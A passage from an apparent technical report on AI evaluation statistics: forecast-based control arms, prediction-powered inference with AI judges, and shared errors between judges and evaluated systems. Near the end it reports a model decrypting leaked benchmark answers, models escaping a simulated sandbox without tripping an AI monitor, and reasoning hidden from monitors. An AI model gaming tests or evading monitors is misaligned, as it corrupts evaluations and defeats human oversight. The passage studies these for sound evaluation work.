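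Chance could explain some of the gap between forecast and result. Five of the 76 people in the control arm succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 15% for the success rate, so the overall forecast of 12% may have been about right. The forecast of 27% for AI users was clearly too high, since only four of 77 succeeded. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval still includes the ratio of 2.25 implied by the forecasts.

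Results from one kind of task may be a poor guide to another. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study of biology problems solved on a computer, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). A predictor based on that study would have predicted far more uplift in the laboratory than the trial found.

In both trials with forecasts, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. This is a good reason not to replace a control arm with experts' expectations, but two trials are too few to show how large such errors usually are or whether future forecasts will also be too high. Both trials tested 2025 AI systems and used human forecasters, so neither shows how well a current language model would have predicted the results. Discounting every forecast of uplift would be risky, because the next AI system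 may provide it.

### Control arms that are hard to recruit and quick to age

METR's follow-up ran into developers' reluctance to work without AI, which will probably grow. METR (2026) reports that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of his no-AI tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

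Random assignment can't correct for this because it happens after developers have chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 25%. If he keeps the five that AI would speed up out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero. METR therefore thinks its new estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, and calls them very weak evidence of how large that benefit is. It also found working time hard to measure when developers ran several AI agents at once.

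A predicted control arm seems most useful when people refuse to work without AI, but those refusals also bias the data the predictor would learn from. A model trained on the tasks developers submitted would have no examples of the ones they held back. METR is considering higher pay, shorter experiments and fixed tasks that everyone must attempt. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none of them. That would make it harder to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

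The laboratory trial had fewer of these problems. The organisers paid novices by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and 64 people in each arm attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. They also blocked AI tools on the control arm's devices and network, including the AI summaries in search results, and only four of the 76 controls reported using AI. But over the eight weeks, people in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, which could make a longer trial harder to run.

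An evaluator could reuse the old controls instead of recruiting new ones. METR counts the measured baseline for novices as one of the laboratory trial's main benefits, because experts had disagreed about it so much. But the baseline will become outdated as the tools available to everyone improve. Suppose free AI tools raise an ordinary novice's success rate from the 2025 control arm's 6.6% to 12%, and 14% succeed with a new system. The new system would appear to add more than seven percentage points if compared with the 2025 control arm, but it would add only two to what people could already do.

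The 2025 controls would still be the right kind of comparison for measuring the effect of all AI tools together, but developers can change too. One told METR that working without AI felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers lose practice at working unaided, control data from 2025 will overstate how fast they now work without AI, and so understate how much AI helps them.

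METR suggests running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. Adding another AI system is easy once participants have been recruited, so several systems could share one new control arm. If evidence is needed constantly, METR suggests a trial that continues recruiting as new models come out, which would keep the control data no more than a few months old.

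## Correcting predictions with a smaller set of real measurements

Prediction-powered inference lets an evaluator use a biased predictor by correcting it with a random sample of real measurements. The name dates from 2023, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians have used the same estimators since the 1970s. The savings depend on the predictor and are often small for a system that is nearly always safe.

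### How the correction works

Suppose the AI judge in the transcript audit is slightly worse than before. Of the developer's 20,000 transcripts, 200 are unsafe. The judge catches 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe | 396 | 19,404 | 19,800 |
| Total | 576 | 19,424 | 20,000 |

The judge matches the experts on 98% of the transcripts but labels 2.9% of all transcripts unsafe, when the true rate is 1%. To correct this estimate, the experts grade a random sample of n = 1,000 transcripts. The other N = 19,000 have only the judge's verdict. The developer then takes three steps, counting "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0.

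1. Average the judge's verdicts over the N transcripts. This gives about 2.88%.
2. Find the judge's mean error on the n graded transcripts. In a typical sample the judge flags 28.8 per 1,000 and the experts find 10, so the error is 1.88 percentage points.
3. Subtract the error from the average, which leaves 1.00%.

The result is unbiased because the sample is random. The judge's mean error on the graded transcripts is, on average, the same as its mean error on the rest, so subtracting it in the third step removes the bias from the first step on average. This holds for any judge. One that flagged every transcript would report 100% in the first step and show an error of 99 points in the second, leaving an estimate of 1%. Unbiased means right on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. Any single audit will still be off by some amount, and a poor judge can make that amount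 larger on average.

### How much weight to give the judge

This judge widens the 95% interval. With the 1,000 expert grades alone, the interval would extend about 0.62 points either way. After the three steps above, it extends about 0.92 points, so the developer would have done better to ignore the judge. The interval is wider because the judge and the experts disagree on about 21 of the 1,000 graded transcripts, while only ten are unsafe, and the number of disagreements varies more from sample to sample than the number of unsafe transcripts.

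The remedy is to use the judge's verdicts at less than full strength. Rearranging the three steps shows how. The corrected estimate is the same as

experts' average on the n transcripts + λ × (judge's average on the N others − judge's average on the n)

with λ equal to 1. The part in brackets shows whether the sample happened to contain unusually many or unusually few flagged transcripts. It is zero on average, so the estimate stays unbiased for any weight λ that the developer fixes in advance. A weight of 0 ignores the judge. The variance of the estimate is

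σ²/n − 2λC/n + λ²V(1/n + 1/N)

where σ² is the variance of the expert grades, V is the variance of the judge's verdicts and C is their covariance, a measure of how far the two move together. The middle term is the benefit of using the judge and the last term is the noise the judge adds. The benefit grows in proportion to λ and the noise in proportion to its square, so the variance is lowest at a weight in between, C/(V(1 + n/N)). With that weight, the variance is

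(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. The first factor is the variance from the expert grades alone, so the second is the share of it that remains.

In the audit, ρ is about 0.52 and ρ² about 0.27. The best weight is about 0.3, which narrows the interval to ±0.53 points. With the judge, 736 expert grades are as precise as 1,000 without it. At GDPval's $86 a review, that saves about $22,700 of the $86,000. Running the judge on more transcripts would barely help, since even an unlimited supply would save only 27% of the expert grades.

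*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns the formula into a planning rule: the share of labels saved is roughly ρ². The rule assumes that predictions greatly outnumber labels. In one of the paper's examples, a model identified types of pancreatic cell almost perfectly, with a ρ² of 0.98, but only 500 unlabelled cells were available, so the number of labels required fell by just 61%, from 785 to 306. In the paper's simulations, the gains levelled off once there were 10 to 20 unlabelled items for each labelled one, and the audit has 19.

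They also give formulas for power, the probability that a study will detect a real difference. Suppose the developer has promised that no more than 1% of answers are unsafe, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a violation if the true rate is 2%. Experts alone would need to grade about 1,540 transcripts. With the judge, they would need to grade about 920, or 40% fewer, because the judge's ρ² rises to 0.42 when the unsafe rate is 2%. Planning a study this way requires knowing how often the judge errs, and a developer usually has only an estimate.

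### Why a judge seldom saves more than half

The savings factor is how many times more real measurements an evaluator would need for the same precision without the predictions. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that it can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.38 in the audit. The limit applies to every unbiased method of combining the same data, provided that verdicts are yes or no, the real measurements are a random sample, and the evaluator has no model of which prompts the judge gets wrong.

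They then showed that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is at least 50% and no higher than the evaluated system's own score. The savings factor is therefore at most 2. For example, if a system answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the judge would get 85% of them right, using the judge can at best halve the number of real measurements.

The factor will often be much smaller. It is at most 1.125 if the new system is right wherever the judge is right, and on some other questions too. An uncorrected judge would also rank such systems in reverse order, because better systems disagree with the judge more often.

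Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they used one model's answers as the answer key for grading another. The factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers in place of human experts, the factor also stayed below 2, though it came close for some of the six chatbots. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of a yes or no raised the factor a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, it rose slightly above 2 for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

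These models date from 2023 and 2024. Both judges and the systems they evaluate are much more accurate now, but the theorem concerns only the gap in accuracy between them. An evaluator testing the newest system may well have no judge that is clearly more accurate than that system.

One way around the limit is to choose a task where judging is much easier than doing. For example, it may be hard to write a program that passes a set of tests but easy to see whether it passed. A judge trained specially for the task might also make far fewer mistakes than the system. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises in proportion to the ratio of the system's mistakes to the judge's. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could reduce the number of real measurements needed by up to a factor of 4, and one that makes a fifth as many could reduce it by up to a factor of 10.

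### Systems that are nearly always safe

In a safety audit, the system's score is the share of its answers that are safe, which here is 99%. The judge agrees with the experts on 97.9% of transcripts. Across 20,000 transcripts, the judge makes 416 mistakes and the system gives 200 unsafe answers. The factor-two limit depends on how these two counts compare, so it would apply here even if the judge were a far more capable model than the system. The savings factor could exceed 2 only if the judge made fewer than 200 mistakes. A factor of 10 would require 40 or fewer, or at least 99.8% agreement with the experts.

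This is because, when unsafe answers are rare, ρ² is approximately the share of unsafe transcripts that the judge catches multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct. In the audit, that is 0.90 × 0.31, or about 0.28. If a judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are unsafe transcripts, it must have at least as many false alarms as correct flags. At most half of its flags are then correct, so the product cannot exceed one half.

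The table shows the same judge auditing systems with different unsafe rates.

| True unsafe rate | Rate the judge reports | Agreement with experts | Largest possible saving in expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 94.0% | 78% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 97.2% | 72% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 97.9% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 98.0% | 4% |

The judge's agreement rate rises as the saving from using it disappears. A developer who chooses a judge by its agreement rate could therefore pay for one that saves almost nothing. The judge also becomes less useful as the system becomes safer.

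Chen and colleagues found this with real data on skin cancer, where 1.8% of 33,126 images showed melanoma. Without predictions, a study would need 1,334 labels to detect a change of one percentage point. Their best image model reduced this to 1,296, even though it ranked images by risk reasonably well. A model that used only facts such as the patient's age and sex, instead of the images, reduced it to 1,299.

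Reducing a judge's false alarms increases the possible saving most. If the judge in the audit wrongly flagged 1% of safe transcripts instead of 2%, the largest possible saving would rise from 27% to 42%. If it caught every unsafe transcript but had the same false alarm rate as before, the largest possible saving would rise only to 33%. A developer who also uses the judge to block unsafe answers might reasonably prioritize catching more of them over reducing false alarms.

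### Choosing which transcripts the experts grade

All of this assumes that the developer chooses the experts' sample without using the judge's verdicts. The developer could instead use the verdicts to decide which transcripts the experts grade. The simplest way is to group the transcripts by the judge's score, draw a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and average the experts' grades. The sample then has the same mix of high-scoring and low-scoring transcripts as the full set, so the correction doesn't have to adjust for that mix afterwards.

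In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the correction adds once an evaluator has grouped the sample. In three collections of human preferences between AI answers, they hid all but a quarter of the human grades. With ten groups, even the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. They suggest starting with the grouped sample and a plain average, and adding more complicated methods only if there is evidence that they help.

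Grading more of the transcripts where the judge's verdicts are uncertain can save much more. In the audit, nearly a third of the flagged transcripts are unsafe, compared with about one in 970 of the others. Suppose the experts grade 300 of the 576 flagged transcripts and 700 of the 19,424 that the judge passed. They then grade 52% of the flagged transcripts and 3.6% of the passed ones, so each graded transcript represents about 1.9 transcripts in the first group and 28 in the second. The variance is about a fifth of what 1,000 grades from an ordinary random sample would give, which is a savings factor of 5. With an ordinary random sample, the same judge could give a factor of at most 1.38.

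But the estimate now depends heavily on the 20 unsafe transcripts the judge missed. There is about a 48% chance that the 700 passed transcripts the experts grade include none of these. In that case, the developer's estimate leaves out the missed transcripts, and the usual interval is too narrow because it treats the judge's miss rate as zero. When the experts find a missed transcript, it counts as 28, so the estimate jumps.

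Liu and colleagues saw a related problem in real data. Unequal sampling reduced the error in some collections but increased it in others, where the judge was confident about items on which human verdicts varied. They also tried spending part of the budget on a pilot to learn where human grades vary most. A cautious version of this gave a smaller error than sampling based on scores alone for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in the preference data it helped in only one of eight set-ups. When the pilot grades were reused in the final estimate, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time.

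A language model can also choose which items to label before the system under test has answered every question. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) gave a model a few labelled examples and had it predict which other items would be most informative. They sampled those items more often and weighted the results to compensate. In the median case, the squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random labelling. A 7-billion-parameter model worked well for choosing items to test a model ten times its size. The method did badly in one test, which the researchers traced to wrong labels in the dataset. Mislabelled items are especially harmful to this method because they look easy, so it seldom selects them and gives a large weight to each one it does select.

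### Savings measured so far

In the test on 568 conversations about security risks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, and its verdicts correlated at about 0.59 with the experts'. Merad and colleagues found that combining 100 expert labels with the judge's verdicts on the other 468 conversations gave estimates as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels would give alone. The variance formula predicts about 140 for the simplest version of the method. The best result came from dividing the conversations into five subject areas and setting a separate weight for each.

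This is a favourable case for a safety evaluation because about half of the conversations involved a risk. If only 1% had, a judge with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate would have saved far less.

Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, compared methods across 47 combinations of dataset, predictor price and budget, counting the cost of both predictions and labels. Standard correction with a tuned weight gave intervals 4.6% to 8.0% narrower than spending the whole budget on labels. Their own method, which chooses between a cheap and an expensive predictor for each item and sends items to a human more often when the expected error is large, narrowed the intervals by about 20%. Plain correction using the cheap predictor made them 5.3% wider, so buying predictions can be worse than spending the whole budget on labels.

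The 20% figure excludes the fully labelled data that the method needs before it starts. An evaluator who audits a system every week could reuse that data across many audits, but for a single audit, collecting it might cancel the saving. The four datasets also did not closely resemble a safety audit: one was artificial, two concerned income and bank marketing, and the fourth was used to check AI-written medical summaries against patient records, some of which the researchers had altered to create mismatches.

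The table converts these results into approximate savings factors. For example, narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take about 1.6 times as many labels.

| Study | Quantity estimated | Method | Savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merad and colleagues | Share of conversations with a security risk | Correction, some versions with chosen labels | 1.43 to 1.57 |
| Brawand and colleagues | Averages in 47 scenarios | Correction with one predictor | 1.1 to 1.2 |
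| Brawand and colleagues | The same | Two predictors and chosen labels | 1.6 |
| Berrada and colleagues | A language model's average loss in classifying text | Chosen labels | 1.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Average blood pressure | Correction | 1.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Share of images with melanoma | Correction | 1.03 |
| Chen and colleagues | Mix of pancreatic cells | Correction | 2.6 |

Only the cell study exceeded 2, with a predictor that was almost never wrong. An evaluator planning a new audit could reasonably hope to save about a third of the labels when failures are common, but should expect to save fewer when they are rare.

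Evaluators often run many small audits, each with too few labels to correct a judge well. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, studied 72 audits that tested whether a model answered election questions differently when the user gave a different race or political party. People rated how similar the answers were for 40 pairs in each audit, for a total of 14,400 ratings. For each audit, the researchers used the other 71 to learn how the judge's scores relate to human ratings, adjusted the judge's scores to match, and then corrected them with the human ratings of its own 40 pairs.

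This narrowed the intervals, and a mistaken adjustment would not have biased them, since each audit still used its own ratings for the correction. But sharing data helps only when the relation between the judge's scores and human ratings is curved. If the judge always scores two points too high, or stretches the scale, the audit's own weight and correction already account for the error. A yes-or-no judge, like the one in the transcript audit, has only two possible scores, and a straight line always fits two points, so its developer would gain nothing from this method.

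### Comparing two systems

A developer about to release a new version may care more about whether its unsafe rate has gone up than about the rate itself. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted the correction to comparisons like this, using six collections of machine translations with human scores. The amount of human annotation saved depends on the squared correlation between the difference in the two systems' human scores on each input and the difference in their automatic metric scores. If a judge is equally harsh on both versions, the harshness cancels out and doesn't reduce the saving.

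The developer should give both versions the same prompts. In these collections, using different inputs for the two systems raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average. The researchers also ranked the automatic metrics by how much human work each would save. This ranking was quite different from the usual ones, which are based on how well metrics agree with humans about which systems are best. So an automatic judge that is good enough to replace human graders may not be the best one to use alongside them.

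As in the security conversations, automatic scores were unsafe on their own. The 95% intervals from one metric based on a language model contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Correcting the metric with human scores brought this close to 95%. But in their ranking experiments, Liu and colleagues found that a method with a smaller error for individual systems could still be worse at picking the best one.

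### Very small samples

The best weight depends on the correlation between the judge and the experts, which the developer usually has to estimate from the same grades. With few grades, that estimate may be so poor that using the judge makes the result less accurate. Mani and colleagues calculated that, for data that follow a bell curve, the judge helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert grades. That threshold is 0.24 with 20 grades and 0.14 with 50. The weight is harder to estimate when failures are rare. In the audit, it depends mainly on how many unsafe transcripts the judge also flagged, and even 1,000 expert grades will include only about nine such transcripts.

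Using the same grades to set the weight and to estimate the rate also introduces a bias, which in the audit makes the system look safer than it is. If the sample contains too few flagged transcripts, the estimate needs an upward correction, but the judge also tends to look less informative, so the weight and the correction are too small. If the sample contains too many, the judge tends to look more informative, and the downward correction is too large. On average, this lowers the estimate by about 0.03 percentage points with 1,000 grades and about 0.3 percentage points with 100 grades. With 100 grades, a true rate of 1% would therefore appear as about 0.7%.

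Mani and colleagues show that the intervals also tend to be too narrow, because the calculation treats the estimated weight as if it were known. Emmenegger and colleagues saw this in simulated audits with very few labels, where intervals contained the true value more often when the researchers left the weight at 1 instead of estimating it. Gao and colleagues found that the standard test for comparing two systems could produce too many type I errors, in which it reported a difference where there was none.

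The developer can remove the bias by cross-fitting, which means splitting the grades in half, using one half to set the weight and the other to make the estimate, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. But each weight then comes from half as many grades, and for bell-curve data the break-even correlation with 20 labels rises from 0.24 to 0.35. Leaving the weight at 1 also removes the bias, though in the transcript audit it would more than double the variance. A weight taken from an earlier audit would probably be better than either, and it can't bias the new estimate because the new grades aren't used to choose it.

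Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels for the standard intervals, and a method that repeatedly resamples the data when there are fewer. This advice suits fairly common outcomes. If 1% of transcripts are unsafe, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing no unsafe ones, in which case resampling would not produce any.

### Grades that are not a random sample

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes, at the same rates, on the graded transcripts as on the rest. Merad and colleagues say this assumption fails more often than any other in practice, typically because the evaluator collected the labels before the data she wants to correct.

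Suppose the developer saves money by reusing expert grades from the previous version of the system. That version was also unsafe 1% of the time, but its writing style led the judge to flag 3% of its safe answers instead of 2%. On the old transcripts, the judge overestimated the unsafe rate by 2.87 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 2.88% it reports for the new version leaves 0.01%, so the system appears almost perfectly safe even though 1% of its answers are unsafe. Using more of the old grades would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

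The same thing can happen within a single audit if experts choose what to read, because they may skip long transcripts or pick the ones that look interesting. Unequal chances of selection, like those in the sample of 300 flagged and 700 passed transcripts, don't by themselves bias the estimate. Brawand and colleagues show that it stays unbiased as long as every item has some chance of selection and the evaluator knows that chance. If nobody knows the chances, the evaluator can't compute the weights.

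Checking a deployed system repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one. Merad and colleagues' software therefore includes intervals that remain valid however often the developer checks. These intervals are wider, and they track the average since monitoring began, so a sudden rise in unsafe answers after a long period with few of them can take a while to detect. The judge's verdicts make each week's estimate more precise, so the developer detects the rise sooner.

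### A judge tuned on the correcting grades

The developer must also correct the judge using grades it has not learned from. If she adjusts its instructions until it agrees with the experts on all 1,000 graded transcripts, but its accuracy on the other 19,000 doesn't improve, the measured error will be zero, so she will subtract nothing and report the judge's raw 2.9%. This makes the system look less safe than it is, but if the judge missed more unsafe answers than it wrongly flagged safe ones, the same mistake would make the system look safer than it is.

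Real tuning would be less extreme, but every change she keeps because it improves agreement on those 1,000 transcripts makes the measured error a little too small. She can avoid this by improving the judge on one set of expert grades and correcting it with another, though this takes more expert time. Cross-fitting also works for the judge if she can retrain it automatically on each half. It is less practical when she rewrites the instructions by hand, because she will remember the first half when she works on the second.

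## When the predictor and the evaluated system share errors

If an AI system misclassifies dangerous chemistry advice as safe, a judge trained on much the same text may make the same error and pass the answer. This kind of dependence, called circularity, can exist between the predictor and either the evaluated system or the data that evaluators use to check the predictor.

### Predictors that have seen the results

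A language model asked to forecast a benchmark score may instead reproduce it from its training data. This may partly explain why the forecasts Shan and colleagues studied were less accurate for systems released after the model's training cutoff.

Leaks can also distort the real measurement. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this on a test of finding obscure information on the web. Answers had leaked into papers, blog posts and public code discussions, where a model could find them while searching. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A score obtained that way overstates the model's ability. If a predictor has learned from the inflated scores of similar models, its forecast may closely match the new inflated score, and the evaluator would take the match as a sign that both are right.

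### Judges that favour related systems

Language models tend to prefer their own writing, so evaluators often choose a judge other than the system under test. The judge may still be biased, because developers often train new models on text that other models wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the judge wrote the training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two small "student" models on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the students against one another.

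The researchers' leakage score measures how much better a student does with the judge that taught it than with the other judge in the pair. If each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 38%, the score would be 24%.

| Pair of judges | Leakage score, Mistral 7B students | Leakage score, Qwen 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
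| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score in the last row doesn't rule out bias, because it compares the two judges with each other and not with people. It would be near zero if neither judge were biased, but also if GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 favoured both students for the same reasons. Leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the judge, and it was worst for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up surface habits such as formatting. Evaluators would find leakage hard to detect because most developers don't disclose their training data.

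Judges also favour models that merely resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), judges marked written answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order.

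Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by taking the rate at which they give the same answer and subtracting the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Across nine judges, the correlation between a model's adjusted similarity to the judge and the marks the judge gave it averaged 0.84. This is partly because better models both resemble the judge more and deserve higher marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

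### The same mistakes from different developers

Choosing a judge from another company avoids the most closely related models, but models across the industry share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models with four-option questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

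On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by more than 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer and a shared architecture together added 14 points, and accuracy added 5. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This is awkward for evaluators, who would normally want the most capable judge available.

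Some of this agreement may come from flawed questions. If an answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer, and the analysis will count it as a shared mistake. But shared mistakes clearly affect judging. A judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer itself, so judges in the study by Kim and colleagues overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. In some cases, they overstated it most for models from their own developer.

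Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and questions with known answers, so neither shows how often current judges overlook the same dangers as current systems. At least one judging fault has become weaker as models have improved. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* and found a strong preference for elaborate answers in cheap models but none in the frontier models, which included Claude Opus 4.8. This preference is a matter of style, though, and better models might lose it while still sharing gaps in knowledge.

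### Tuning the judge and training against it

A developer who adjusts a judge until it agrees with a set of expert grades can no longer use those grades to measure its error. A subtler problem arises when the checking data contain only failures that people found. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests and revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It then estimated how many cases the monitor missed by running it on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand. Cheating that people notice is probably easier to detect, so a monitor may catch a larger share of those examples than of all cheating. The institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

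The evaluated system's errors can also come to depend on the judge's errors, when a developer trains the system to avoid answers the judge flags. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are unsafe, the judge flags four in five of them, and the training removes nine-tenths of the unsafe answers the judge can detect but none of the others.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers the judge flags | 4.0% | 0.4% |
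| Unsafe answers the judge misses | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| True unsafe rate | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Share of unsafe answers the judge catches | 80% | 29% |

The system is safer, but the failure rate measured by the judge has fallen tenfold, while the true rate has fallen by less than a factor of four. The judge hasn't changed, but its catch rate fell because training removed the failures it was good at catching. An 80% catch rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the judge's accuracy afterwards. A different judge with the same blind spots would do no better.

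Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* that a system trained against a biased judge may learn to produce irrelevant features the judge favors, such as length or a confident tone, instead of better answers. They distinguish these biases from a judge's errors, which come from lack of knowledge or poor reasoning. GPT-4o-mini showed a strong bias when Xu and colleagues gave it pairs of answers with equally good content, preferring the more elaborate one every time.

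### Two worlds with the same report

The judge's verdicts cannot be used to tell what it misses. Suppose the judge in the transcript audit flags 200 of the 20,000 transcripts, and every flag is correct. Those 200 could be all the transcripts that should have been flagged, or there could be others that the judge missed.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe transcripts the judge flags | 200 | 200 |
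| Unsafe transcripts the judge passes | 0 | 600 |
| Rate the judge reports | 1% | 1% |
| True unsafe rate | 1% | 4% |
| Agreement with experts | 100% | 97% |

The judge's output could be identical in the two worlds, including its confidence in each verdict, because a judge that overlooks a danger may be quite sure that the transcript is safe. Running it again would give the same answer. A good record of agreement would not rule out World B either. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with a 97% agreement rate can misestimate the true rate by up to three percentage points in either direction, and in World B it is off by the full three. If the developer knew only that the judge agreed with experts on 97% of the transcripts and flagged 1% of them, the true rate could be anywhere from 2%, if every flag were a false alarm, to 4%, if every flag were correct.

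The 600 missed transcripts might contain dangers that neither the system nor the judge understood, or that the system concealed. UK AISI's tests show that concealment is becoming easier. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December 2026 findings, describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. An AI monitor watched the models' actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all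 the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

Letting the judge read the system's reasoning should help, but less than it used to. The institute found that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A judge will learn less from a model's written reasoning as the model becomes able to work out more without writing it down.

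### Why more judges help so little

An evaluator might hope that a panel of judges would catch what one judge misses. That depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. If every judge's errors have the same variance, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the average of k judges keeps this share of one judge's error variance:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Averaging five judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 leaves (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5, or 68%, of a single judge's error variance. If their errors were independent, 20% would remain.

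| Correlation between judges' errors | 5 judges | 20 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 34% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 62% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 91% | 90% |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some tasks. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. Errors correlated at about 0.65 between models of average accuracy from different companies. Part of this correlation probably comes from the human ratings, since an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

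Safety evaluators usually care more about unsafe answers that the whole panel passes. In World B, each judge catches a quarter of the unsafe transcripts. Five such judges would together catch 76% if their misses were independent and one flag were enough to catch a transcript. If they all missed the same transcripts, they would still catch only 25%, and their unanimous verdict on the other 600 transcripts would look like strong evidence of safety. Disagreement within a panel is still useful because it shows the developer which transcripts at least one judge got wrong.

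### Correcting a judge without expert grades

Another way to avoid paying experts is to estimate the judge's bias from its own verdicts and subtract it. Xu and colleagues show that the usual method can't do this. It applies when a judge compares pairs of answers, and the evaluator suspects that it favours elaborate ones. The model behind the method says that

apparent quality = true quality + c × elaboration

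where c is the strength of the bias. The verdicts reveal only the apparent quality. Suppose the judge consistently rates elaborate answers one unit higher than terse ones. Perhaps they are one unit better and the judge is fair, or perhaps they are no better and c is 1. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts. The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of real judgments, where every value of c fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons did nothing to narrow it down.

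Software that applies the method still produces a result, but only because it has a built-in assumption that elaborate answers are no better on average. Where that was true, the correction worked well. With Llama 3.1 8B as judge, the ranking recovered 82% of the five best answers, up from 50% without the correction. Where elaborate answers were better, the correction removed credit for real quality along with the bias. In a simulation with an unbiased judge, it lowered the share recovered from 86% to 79%.

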